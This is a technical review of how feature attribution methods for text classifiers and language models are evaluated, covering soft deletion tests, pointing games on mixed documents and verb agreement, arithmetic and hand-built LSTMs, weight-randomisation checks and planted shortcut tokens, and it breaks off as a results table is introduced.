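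Scores can still differ between models after normalisation. On long Yelp reviews, the best method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well, but they did not test this.

### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

In an ordinary deletion test, every method removes the same number of words. A newer design by Zhao and Shan (2024) drops this rule to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treats them as probabilities. To measure sufficiency, it keeps a word with a score of 0.8 in 80% of random draws and zeroes the word's embedding in the rest. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes the word in 80% of draws.

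The test is for models that generate text, so it looks at the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance between these probabilities for the intact text and for a text that keeps words according to their scores. Let $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the same distance when the scores decide which words to remove, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

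$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}$$

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher is better for both, unlike in the older definition of sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text, which by itself improves sufficiency. They measured the effect on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model.

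| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table, mostly by keeping at least about four times as many words. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did better than random, and it also kept far more words than the other methods.

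Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, $\pi$. It raises all the scores for a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average comes out right:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. For example, $\alpha = 0.5$ turns scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which keeps their order but raises the expected number of words kept from 0.84 to 1.4. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS, for sufficiency, and π-Soft-NC, for comprehensiveness.

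They applied the corrected measures to Llama and Mistral-7B, another open language model, on five datasets. No method dominated on sufficiency. Excluding ReAGent, which was slower and did worse, the methods averaged between 0.487 and 0.505 on one model, compared with 0.427 for random relevance scores. On the other model, they averaged between 0.454 and 0.467, compared with 0.365. All the methods now beat random scores on average, but they differ little from one another.

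Most methods also beat random scores only when more than half of the input remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may put their top words in the wrong order. Wrong ordering would be the bigger problem for anyone who looks at only the few strongest words in a heat map.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but there are reasons to discount this. On one model it led by only 0.520 to 0.517, and random scores reached 0.499. On the other, its lead comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, where it scored 2.398. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing the entire text did. Without BoolQ, its average on that model would be 0.55, behind attention and value zeroing at 0.57. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also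 chose the number of network layers that gave Grad-ELLM the best score, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

The correction has drawbacks. With 19 values of $\pi$ and 15 random draws for each, one measure takes 285 model runs per output. Raising scores to a power also changes their relative sizes, which soft deletion was meant to use, so the test no longer evaluates the scores exactly as the method produced them. The correction also doesn't address damage from unfamiliar inputs. Zhao and Shan intended soft deletion to reduce that damage, but each draw still leaves a text with zeroed words, and Huang and Chan accept that such inputs may differ from natural text.

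## Texts in which the location of the evidence is known: mixed documents and verb agreement

Deletion tests judge a method by how a model responds to damaged text. Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that leave every sentence intact. In both, the tester knows roughly where the evidence for the model's output should be and checks whether the word with the highest relevance score is there. This check is called a pointing game, a term from computer vision. A method's accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of possible hits.

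### Mixed documents

The first test suits tasks such as topic classification, where a few words or phrases can be enough to identify the topic. Poerner and colleagues split the test posts of the 20 Newsgroups corpus into sentences, shuffled them and joined them ten at a time into what they call hybrid documents. Each word keeps the label of the post it came from, so nobody has to mark the evidence by hand.

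A trained network then assigns the hybrid $X$ a topic $f(X)$, and the attribution method scores every word with that topic as the target class. Let $t^*$ be the position of the highest-scored word, and $y(X, t^*)$ the label of the post it came from. The method gets a hit if

$$y(X, t^*) = f(X)$$

In one example, the network classified a hybrid containing the sentence "The Armenians just shot and shot" as talk.politics.mideast. LIMSSE, the version of LIME that runs the network on short substrings, gave its highest score to a word in the fragment from the Middle East group, which counted as a hit. The gradient length, computed here from the probability, was highest for "denominational", which came from a different group, so it did not count as a hit.

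If none of the ten sentences comes from the predicted topic, no method can score a hit. Poerner and colleagues discarded such hybrids, which made up 14 to 20% of the newsgroup hybrids, depending on the network. They also ran the test on Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative and discarded fewer than 0.1% of those hybrids.

For each corpus they trained five networks: an LSTM, a GRU (similar to an LSTM but with fewer gates), a convolutional network, and "quasi-recurrent" versions of the LSTM and GRU. A quasi-recurrent network first applies filters to windows of five words, then uses gates to combine the results.

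### Verb agreement

The second test is for tasks in which the evidence can be far from the point where the model makes its prediction. An English verb is singular or plural depending on its subject, and the nearby words may not show which noun is the subject. Poerner and colleagues compare "the children in the green house said that the big telescope" with "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope". The next verb is singular in the first case and plural in the second, although both texts end in the same three words.

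The verb agreement test used about 1.6 million Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had annotated automatically. Four recurrent networks each read only the words before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. All four were right at least 98.5% of the time. When the prediction is correct, the word that the attribution method scores highest should be the subject. A looser criterion applies whether or not the prediction is correct, and requires only that the highest-scoring word be a noun of the predicted number.

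In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", the network is given everything before the bracket and predicts a singular verb. A method meets both criteria if it scores "link" highest, but only the looser one if it scores "editor" highest, because "editor" is a singular noun but not the subject. One version of LIMSSE scored "editor" highest. In "few if any events in history [are]", a version of integrated gradients based on vector length scored "history" highest, which meets neither criterion because "history" is singular and the network had predicted a plural verb.

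### What the pointing games found

The table gives pointing-game accuracies. The agreement column uses the strict criterion and shows the range over the four recurrent networks.

| Method | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Yelp, LSTM | Agreement, hit on subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.19–0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56–0.81 |
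| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.85–0.91 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86–0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 0.66–0.67 |

On the convolutional network, LRP and gradient × input tie at 0.89, as expected, because they compute nearly the same scores there. On the LSTM, LRP scores 0.79 and gradient × input 0.59. Poerner and colleagues used the LRP rule that gives gates no relevance. LRP with this rule also beat gradient × input in Arras and colleagues' deletion test on an LSTM. The two results support each other because they come from different groups and different kinds of test.

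The gradient length, which ranks words exactly as SA does, is barely better than chance on the newsgroup LSTM. Poerner and colleagues assume it fails because it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient length also ignores signs on the convolutional network, where it reaches 0.79. Gradient × input keeps the sign, but its accuracy also drops sharply on the LSTM, so the LSTM's gradients seem to be a poor guide. They had expected the cause to be the levelling-off of the tanh function, which integrated gradients should correct, but integrating raised the accuracy only from 0.59 to 0.60. They suggest that 50 integration steps may have been too few.

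Yelp separates the methods less well because random guessing scores high on it. With only two labels, most of the ten sentences in a document usually have the predicted label. If half of all sentences came from positive reviews and the network always predicted the majority label, a randomly chosen sentence would match the prediction 62% of the time, and an uneven mix of labels would raise that figure. The actual random scores were 0.66 to 0.70, which leaves only about 0.3 between guessing and a perfect score, compared with nearly 0.8 on the newsgroups. The gradient length scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on the five Yelp networks, no better than guessing, as expected from its formula when there are two opposed classes.

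Methods that explain one class score have a further problem when there are only two classes. A network can predict "positive" by raising the positive score or by lowering the negative one, and a heat map of the positive score shows only the first. On the convolutional Yelp network, LRP and gradient × input both scored about 0.86 when computed from the class score, but gradient × input scored 0.95 when computed from the probability. Poerner and colleagues suggest giving such networks a single output, so that evidence against one class is also evidence for the other.

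In the agreement test, the subject comes directly before the verb in about two-thirds of the sentences, so a baseline that always chooses the last word scores about 0.66. LRP scored 0.90 on the GRU. Even if it found the subject in all of the easy cases, it must also have found it in at least 70% of the others.

The looser criterion is most useful in the about 20,000 sentences where the network predicted the wrong number for the verb. The subject doesn't have the predicted number in these sentences, so it can't count as a hit, and a method that only locates subjects would score close to zero. LRP's top word was a noun of the wrongly predicted number in 52 to 63% of these sentences, compared with about 12% for a random word and 9 to 19% for the gradient length. This is some of the best evidence in the study that LRP reflects the network's behavior rather than English grammar.

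### Why LIMSSE wins one test and loses the other

LIMSSE runs the network on substrings of at most six words, which is enough when the evidence is local. A substring containing "Armenians" gets a high score for the Middle East group wherever it appears in the document.

Agreement depends on how distant words relate. In one of Poerner and colleagues' examples, the network has to predict "is" some words after the phrase "information about the return of the christian religion to the islands". The subject is "information". A substring containing both "information" and "religion" would need at least eight words, which is longer than the substrings LIMSSE samples, so its samples never show which noun the network relies on when both are present. In a substring such as "christian religion to the", the network can base a singular prediction only on "religion". LIMSSE therefore highlighted any singular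 noun, whatever its role in the sentence. Its accuracy of 0.62 to 0.67 is no better than always choosing the last word.

The mixed-document test may also overstate LIMSSE's accuracy. The answer key labels each sentence by its origin, regardless of its neighbours, and LIMSSE likewise scores short pieces of text mostly in isolation. Suppose a network determines the topic from the opening sentence and discounts whatever follows. LIMSSE would miss this and could give its top score to a later sentence on the same topic, which would still count as a hit.

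LIMSSE did worse on nearly every network when its weights were fitted to the predicted label for each substring instead of the class score. The label-based version scored only 0.41 to 0.44 on verb agreement.

### Comparison with human highlights

Poerner and colleagues ran the same methods on the unmixed newsgroup posts that Mohseni and Ragan's volunteers had annotated. A method scored a hit if its top word was one the annotator had highlighted. The table compares the results for the LSTM and its quasi-recurrent version. It includes cell decomposition, which tracks how much of each word's contribution to the network's memory survives until the end of the text.

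| Method | LSTM, mixed | LSTM, human | Quasi-LSTM, mixed | Quasi-LSTM, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

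The six methods rank in the same order in the LSTM columns. The large gaps between scores are real, but there are too few annotated posts to interpret small ones such as 0.76 against 0.74. The agreement suggests that mixed documents can stand in for annotated posts, which is useful because they need no annotators and are available in thousands. It is weaker evidence that the methods are faithful to the network, because both tests reward words that fit the topic, and a network may rely on other words.

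The quasi-LSTM columns show how coarse the mixed-document test is. Cell decomposition falls from 0.80 on that test to 0.51 against the human key. Poerner and colleagues think the method often credits the wrong word within the five-word window. A neighbouring word usually belongs to the same sentence, so it still counts as a hit on the mixed-document test but not against the human key.

### When a flawed answer key gives the wrong ranking

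The agreement test, like the mixed reviews, has an imperfect answer key. The word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural, but it isn't a noun, so a method that correctly identifies the network's use of "few" gets no hit. Poerner and colleagues still trust the comparisons between methods.

They are right to do so when the flaws lower every method's score by about the same amount. Suppose that in 100 mixed posts, the network relies on a word from the matching group in 90 and on a stray word from another group in 10. A perfectly faithful method scores 0.90. A noisier method, whose mistakes are unrelated to the flaws in the key, scores lower, so the ranking is correct.

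A method that ignores the network and picks the word most typical of the predicted topic in the training corpus could score 1.00 and beat the faithful method. None of the methods in the study works this way, but some methods do draw on training statistics, such as those that give suppressor variables no importance. A pointing game is a poor test of such methods. It is also a poor way to separate methods with similar scores near the top, since a method at 0.86 may have lost the remaining points to errors in the key.

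The pointing game also ignores every word but the top-ranked one. On one mixed Yelp review, LRP and LIMSSE both scored a hit, but LRP concentrated its relevance on fewer words, which Poerner and colleagues considered cleaner. The test cannot measure this difference or detect relevance scores with the wrong sign or size further down the ranking.

Mixed documents also differ from the posts used in training. Their sentences are grammatical but unrelated, and no training post mixes text from several newsgroups. The discarded hybrids suggest that the networks sometimes classified such documents poorly, although their accuracy on ordinary posts was also only 70.5 to 73.5%.

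### Mixed documents after 2018

*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) applied the same design to question answering. It mixed the facts relevant to a question with "fake facts" taken from elsewhere, and counted a hit when the top-scored fact was a real fact.

The assumption about where the evidence lies is harder to defend for some tasks than for others. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) joined sentences written by people with sentences written by ChatGPT. They checked whether each method's top-scoring word came from the kind of text the detector had named. Averaged over three detectors, the results were 0.692 for SHAP, 0.589 for Anchors, 0.565 for random scores and 0.546 for LIME. As on Yelp, there are only two classes, which leaves little room to score above chance.

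Schoenegger and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a detector to rely mainly on material from the class it predicts, especially if the detector is accurate. But while building a different test, they noticed that inserting random words made detectors rate machine-written text as more human, probably because the text became less coherent. Shuffling sentences also reduces coherence, so a detector might label a hybrid "human" because its sentences don't fit together. In that case, no single sentence contains the evidence, and the answer key is meaningless.

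*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. Its Sequence Pointing Game joins segments from different classes, cut to equal length, in random order. It uses only segments that the network classifies correctly with at least 75% confidence, which removes many of the misleading fragments. Each method is applied to both classes in turn, and its score is the average share of positive relevance that falls in the matching segment, so every positively scored word counts.

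Guessing scores 50%, and so does any method that produces the same heat map for both classes. If a share $p$ of the relevance falls in the first segment, the average score over the two classes is $(p + (1 - p))/2$, which is always one half. Attention weights scored exactly 50% for this reason.

On ordinary BERT models, gradient × input was no better than guessing, with 45% on news topics, 49% on film reviews and 47% on hate speech. Its score of 0.89 on Poerner and colleagues' convolutional network therefore does not carry over to transformers. LIME reached 80% on news but only 60% on film reviews. A sampling version of SHAP did better on both, with 83% and 71%. Wang and colleagues also tested their own modified BERT, which yields relevance scores directly from its computation. It scored 88% on news and 70% on film reviews, but these figures come from a different model, so they reflect differences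 between the models as well as the methods.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that generate text. Each test text consists of a story passage, a science passage that contains the answer to a question, and then the question. The paper examines which words influence the first word of the model's answer. The science passage always comes second, so a method that favours recent words has an advantage. Randomising the order of the passages, as Wang and colleagues do, would remove that advantage.

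### Agreement in larger language models

A language model that predicts the next word has to choose which verb to use as well as whether it is singular or plural. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives the example "At the polling station people [vote]". The plural comes from "people", but "polling station" explains why the verb is "vote" and not "sing". A method that highlights "polling station" may be right and still fail the agreement test.

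To address this, they replaced the model's last layer with a small one trained to predict only singular or plural, and explained that layer's output. They also relaxed the criterion. The highest-scored noun of the predicted number has to score higher than every noun of the other number, and other words don't count, so "few" can no longer cause a miss. On newspaper sentences, where random scores get about 0.5, gradient × input reached 0.55 on a transformer and 0.45 on an LSTM. Integrated gradients did better on the LSTM (0.82), while SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, did better on the transformer (0.84, against 0.73 for integrated gradients).

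Ding and Koehn call this a test of plausibility, not faithfulness, and one of their examples supports this. A small transformer was given "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery". All three use gradients, so they may share the same error. Or the network may have relied on "recovery", in which case the strict version of the test would penalise the methods for correctly identifying the word it used.

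Other researchers used verb agreement to study the models instead of the attribution methods. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied LRP to LSTM language models and found that they handled agreement better where subjects received higher scores than other words. This is consistent with the assumption that a successful model relies on the subject, but only if LRP's scores are accurate. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) compares the subject's score under the correct and incorrect verb forms. The subject therefore needs to score higher with the correct form than with the incorrect one, but not higher than every other word.

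*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* has the broadest comparison on transformers, with 29,000 samples from natural sentences. It applies the attribution methods to the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. Anything that supports both forms equally cancels out, which deals with the "polling station" problem without changing the model. A method gets a hit if either of its top two tokens belongs to the subject.

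| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient length | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit splits the model's output into contributions from each layer and traces the attention layers' contributions back to the words. LRP and AttnLRP differ mainly in how they treat the multiplication of attention weights by the signals they control. LRP gives all the relevance to the signal, while AttnLRP splits it equally between the two. On Arras and colleagues' LSTM, using an equal split to choose which words to delete did no better than choosing them at random. In the tests here, the equal split does better than LRP's rule on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2.

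The gradient length ties for first place on BERT but is close to random on Llama. The larger models of each family show much the same pattern, and the paper does not explain why the families differ. A ranking obtained on one kind of transformer therefore does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

The labels that mark the correct subject need checking. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as correct, even when it belonged to a different verb. With those labels, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small. A score of 1 means that a subject token always ranks first, and always ranking second would give 0.5. With corrected labels, the score was 0.81. This increase of about 0.21 is larger than the 0.17 gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model and measure.

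## Models whose reasons are known: arithmetic tasks, hand-built networks and planted shortcuts

A verb-agreement test scores an attribution method by whether it picks out the subject, but the network may have relied on another word. Testers can reduce this doubt by using a network whose rule they know. They can train a tiny network to do arithmetic, set a network's weights by hand, or plant an artificial pattern in the training data of an ordinary classifier and confirm that the classifier learned it. Arithmetic and hand-built networks leave little doubt about the rule, but they are very unlike the models people use. Planted patterns work with ordinary models, but testers are less certain what rule the model follows.

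### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues included an arithmetic test in their 2019 comparison of attribution methods for LSTMs. Each input is a sequence of pairs. Two of the pairs have a number in the first slot and a zero in the second, and all the others have them the other way round. The network must add the two first-slot numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. For example, take the sequence

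$$(0,\ 0.7),\ (0.9,\ 0),\ (0,\ 0.5),\ (0.6,\ 0),\ (0,\ 0.8)$$

The answer is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. The correct relevance scores are 0.9 and 0.6 for addition, 0.9 and −0.6 for subtraction, and zero for the other three pairs in both tasks.

They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a memory of a single number. The training sequences had 4 to 10 pairs and the test sequences had 13 or 14, so a network that had memorised its training data would have failed. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate.

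On addition, four methods gave scores that correlated almost perfectly with the two numbers: gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition, and LRP with the rule that gives gates no relevance. Each put more than 99.6% of its relevance on the two correct pairs. The three other versions of LRP failed. The best of them, which splits relevance equally between gate and signal, had correlations of 29% and 51%.

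Subtraction was harder. The table gives percentages, and the ideal values are 100, −100 and 100.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the right pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
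| LRP, equal split | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, split by absolute values | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional split | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

Two versions of LRP did no better than a method that spread its relevance evenly over all the pairs, which would put about 15% of it on the right ones.

The tasks differ because the order of the numbers matters in subtraction but not in addition. To subtract, a network has to store the order, and it uses its gates for this. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are saturated, meaning they are on the flat part of their curve. The method splits each gate's effect into a sum of separate contributions, which is a poor approximation on that part of the curve.

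They blame occlusion's errors on unfamiliar inputs. The network always saw two relevant numbers in training, so its output may be erratic when one is missing. A missing number can't be the whole explanation, because three-quarters of occlusion's relevance went to pairs that the network should ignore, and blanking out one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. But blanking a pair also turns it into two zeros, which never occurred in training. If the network uses the second slot to control its gates, such a pair could disturb its memory. Occlusion would then correctly measure the effect of blanking, and its scores would be wrong only as a description of how the network handles complete sequences.

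Arras and colleagues left SA out of the table because it performed poorly. Its poor performance follows from its formula, which is based on slope. A network that adds up the first slots has the same slope for each of them, whether the slot contains 0.9 or 0, so SA gives every pair the same relevance.

"Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations" calls the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on real text. It is clearly not sufficient. The test suits gradient × input because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers, but that method fell well behind LRP in the deletion test on the sentiment LSTM. Whether the test is necessary is more doubtful, since contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but did nearly as well as LRP at finding words that supported the right sentiment.

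### Networks with weights set by hand

A trained network can reach the right answers in an unexpected way. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, ruled this out by setting every weight of four LSTMs by hand. The networks read strings of letters or brackets and never make a mistake on their tasks. Hao then compared the heat maps from five attribution methods with the heat maps people would expect given the tasks.

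The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its memory is a counter that goes up by a fixed amount for each a and down by the same amount for each b, so the two letters should get scores of similar size and opposite sign. With gradient × input and integrated gradients they did, and with occlusion they nearly did. Hao's "saliency" method adds up the signed derivatives for each letter. The derivatives for a and b are exact opposites, so they cancel and every letter gets zero. SA squares the derivatives first, which prevents the cancellation but loses the sign.

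LRP failed on strings such as "aabbb". The first four letters cancel out, so the counter is back at zero before the last b. LRP gives that b all the relevance, although each of the first four letters moved the counter just as far.

This failure seems to be numerical. Hao loosened the gates so that the counter slightly missed zero. LRP blanked out the opening letters in only 0.2% of test strings when the counter missed by about 0.009 on average, but in 92.3% when it missed by about 0.00002. The stabiliser in LRP's denominator was 0.001, far larger than the counter value in the second case. This problem may be rare in practice, because a trained network has many memory cells and they are unlikely to all return to zero together.

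Two other networks solve the same task in different ways. Both check whether a string contains an "a" followed by a "b", with or without other letters between them, or one of three similar patterns ("bc", "cd" and "dc"). In "aacb", only the two a's and the b matter.

One of these networks counts letters and completed patterns. On "aacb", integrated gradients gave relevance to the a's as well as the b. Occlusion and gradient × input gave the a's zero relevance, because removing either a leaves the other to complete the pattern. LRP also gave the a's no relevance, because only the b directly raises the counter that determines the output.

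Even complete knowledge of a network is not enough to determine what the scores should be. Hao expected the a's to get nonzero scores because they are part of the pattern, but zero is the correct score for the effect of removing just one of them.

The second network imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that remembers only its current state and updates it with each letter. Saliency, gradient × input and LRP put all their relevance on the last letter. Occlusion gave the irrelevant c a nonzero score, because a blanked-out letter resets this network to its initial state and so erases the a's from memory. Deleting the c instead would have left "aab", which the network classifies exactly like the original, so the c would have looked irrelevant.

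Hao also ran a deletion test on both networks, repeatedly removing the highest-scored letter and recomputing the scores until no pattern was left. The table shows the average percentage of each string that had to be removed, so lower is better. Every string of these four letters is a valid input, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs does not apply.

| Method | Counting network | State network |
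|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency (signed sum) | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The two networks classify every string identically, yet integrated gradients produces an order close to the best possible on one and close to random on the other. The quality of an explanation therefore depends on how a network computes its answer as well as on the answer itself. Users of a trained network can't see which kind of computation it performs, which is Hao's main reason for being sceptical of heat maps.

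The fourth network takes a sequence of brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. For "[([]" the answer is ")", because the round bracket is the last one still unclosed. All gradient-based methods returned zero for every bracket, because the network's units were so saturated that their gradients vanished. LRP highlighted the last unclosed bracket whenever there was one. It also gave smaller scores to the other unclosed brackets, which matches a formula in the network that weights them by powers of two. Occlusion highlighted the last unclosed bracket only sometimes.

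Some of these failures come from extreme weights. When Hao raised one constant in the counting network from 8 to 64, the network's counter step changed by less than 0.001, but the heat maps from integrated gradients changed visibly. Gradient × input gave only zeros at both settings. Training rarely produces units as saturated as these, so the blank heat maps exaggerate the problem for ordinary LSTMs.

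Hand-built networks also exist for newer architectures. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the network's internal representation, which makes the network easier to interpret than a trained one. The paper therefore warns that results on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones, and that some methods may depend on features that only trained models have.

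### Scrambling the weights

A tester who doesn't know a network's reasons can still erase them and check whether the scores change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. A heat map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. In a second check, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

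Adebayo and colleagues ran both checks on image classifiers. Plain gradients passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heat maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The researchers conclude that a convincing heat map is not evidence that a method describes the model.

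With random weights, the heat maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of the object, and the sizes of the scores stayed strongly correlated with the original sizes. But when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs of the scores, which did not stay correlated, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an image network fell close to zero after the last layer was randomised.

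The three-word sci.space classifier shows why the sizes can persist. Its values for "orbit", "the" and "patient" are 2, 0.1 and 1.5, and LRP multiplies each by a weight. With most random weights, "the" will still come last in size, because a value of 0.1 contributes little to almost any linear classifier. The sizes should persist here because the contributions remain similar in size. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues more generally that a method can fail the check for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and that the original results may be skewed for methods whose signs carry meaning.

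Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good heat map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

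Passing the weight check is weak evidence for a method. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and gave every word a random score would pass. The check can detect a method that ignores the model, but it can't rank methods that use it.

### How to plant a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the task. For example, film reviews on IMDB sometimes contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", and earlier studies found that BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of such reviews. Finding shortcuts is one of the main practical uses of relevance scores. Testers can check how well the scores do this by planting a shortcut themselves, so that they know which words the model relies on.

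Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets in this way and found deficiencies in gradient heat maps, attention weights, and models that select their own supporting words (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*). Their experiments were mostly on images. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) presents the most detailed version of the protocol for text.

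Bastings and colleagues start with an ordinary dataset and add tokens that never occur in it, such as "#0" and "#1", to the model's vocabulary. They draw texts from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each text by a rule about the tokens, regardless of what the text expresses. Adding these texts to the original data makes the training set 20% larger. They then train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.

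They used three rules:

- With a single token, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third token is also in the text.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and the first one gives the label, so "#0" before "#1" means label 0.

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts better, because a "3" indicates a bad review only when it comes before something like "out of 10".

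Two checks show whether the model learned the rule, both using a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. The model trained on the mixed data should label nearly all of these texts correctly, and the model trained on the original data should label only about half correctly. In the experiments, models trained on the mixed data were always at least 99.7% accurate, and those trained on the original data scored 50%. The 50% score shows that the rest of the text doesn't help predict these labels, so the higher accuracy must come from the planted tokens. Training on the mixed data also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models still had to learn the original task.

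These checks are more convincing for the single-token rule than for the other two. A model that treated "#0" as a sign of label 0 in any context would also get every text in the token-in-context test set right, and a faithful method would then mark only one of the two tokens. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues inserted lone tokens into part of the original training data without changing the labels, so that a model that ignored the context would make mistakes on those texts. But the test set contains no texts with lone tokens, so the checks do not confirm that the model uses both tokens.

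The last step compares each method's ranking with the planted tokens. Precision@k is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that appear among the method's top $k$, averaged over all texts $x$ in the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $k$ is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. The mean rank is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token, averaged over texts. If a method ranks "#0" first and "#1" seventh, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 7.

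### Which methods found the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM on SST-2 film-review sentences, full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The table gives the precision of three methods. The LIME figures are for 3,000 altered copies of each text, in which a symbol for unknown words replaces the removed words.

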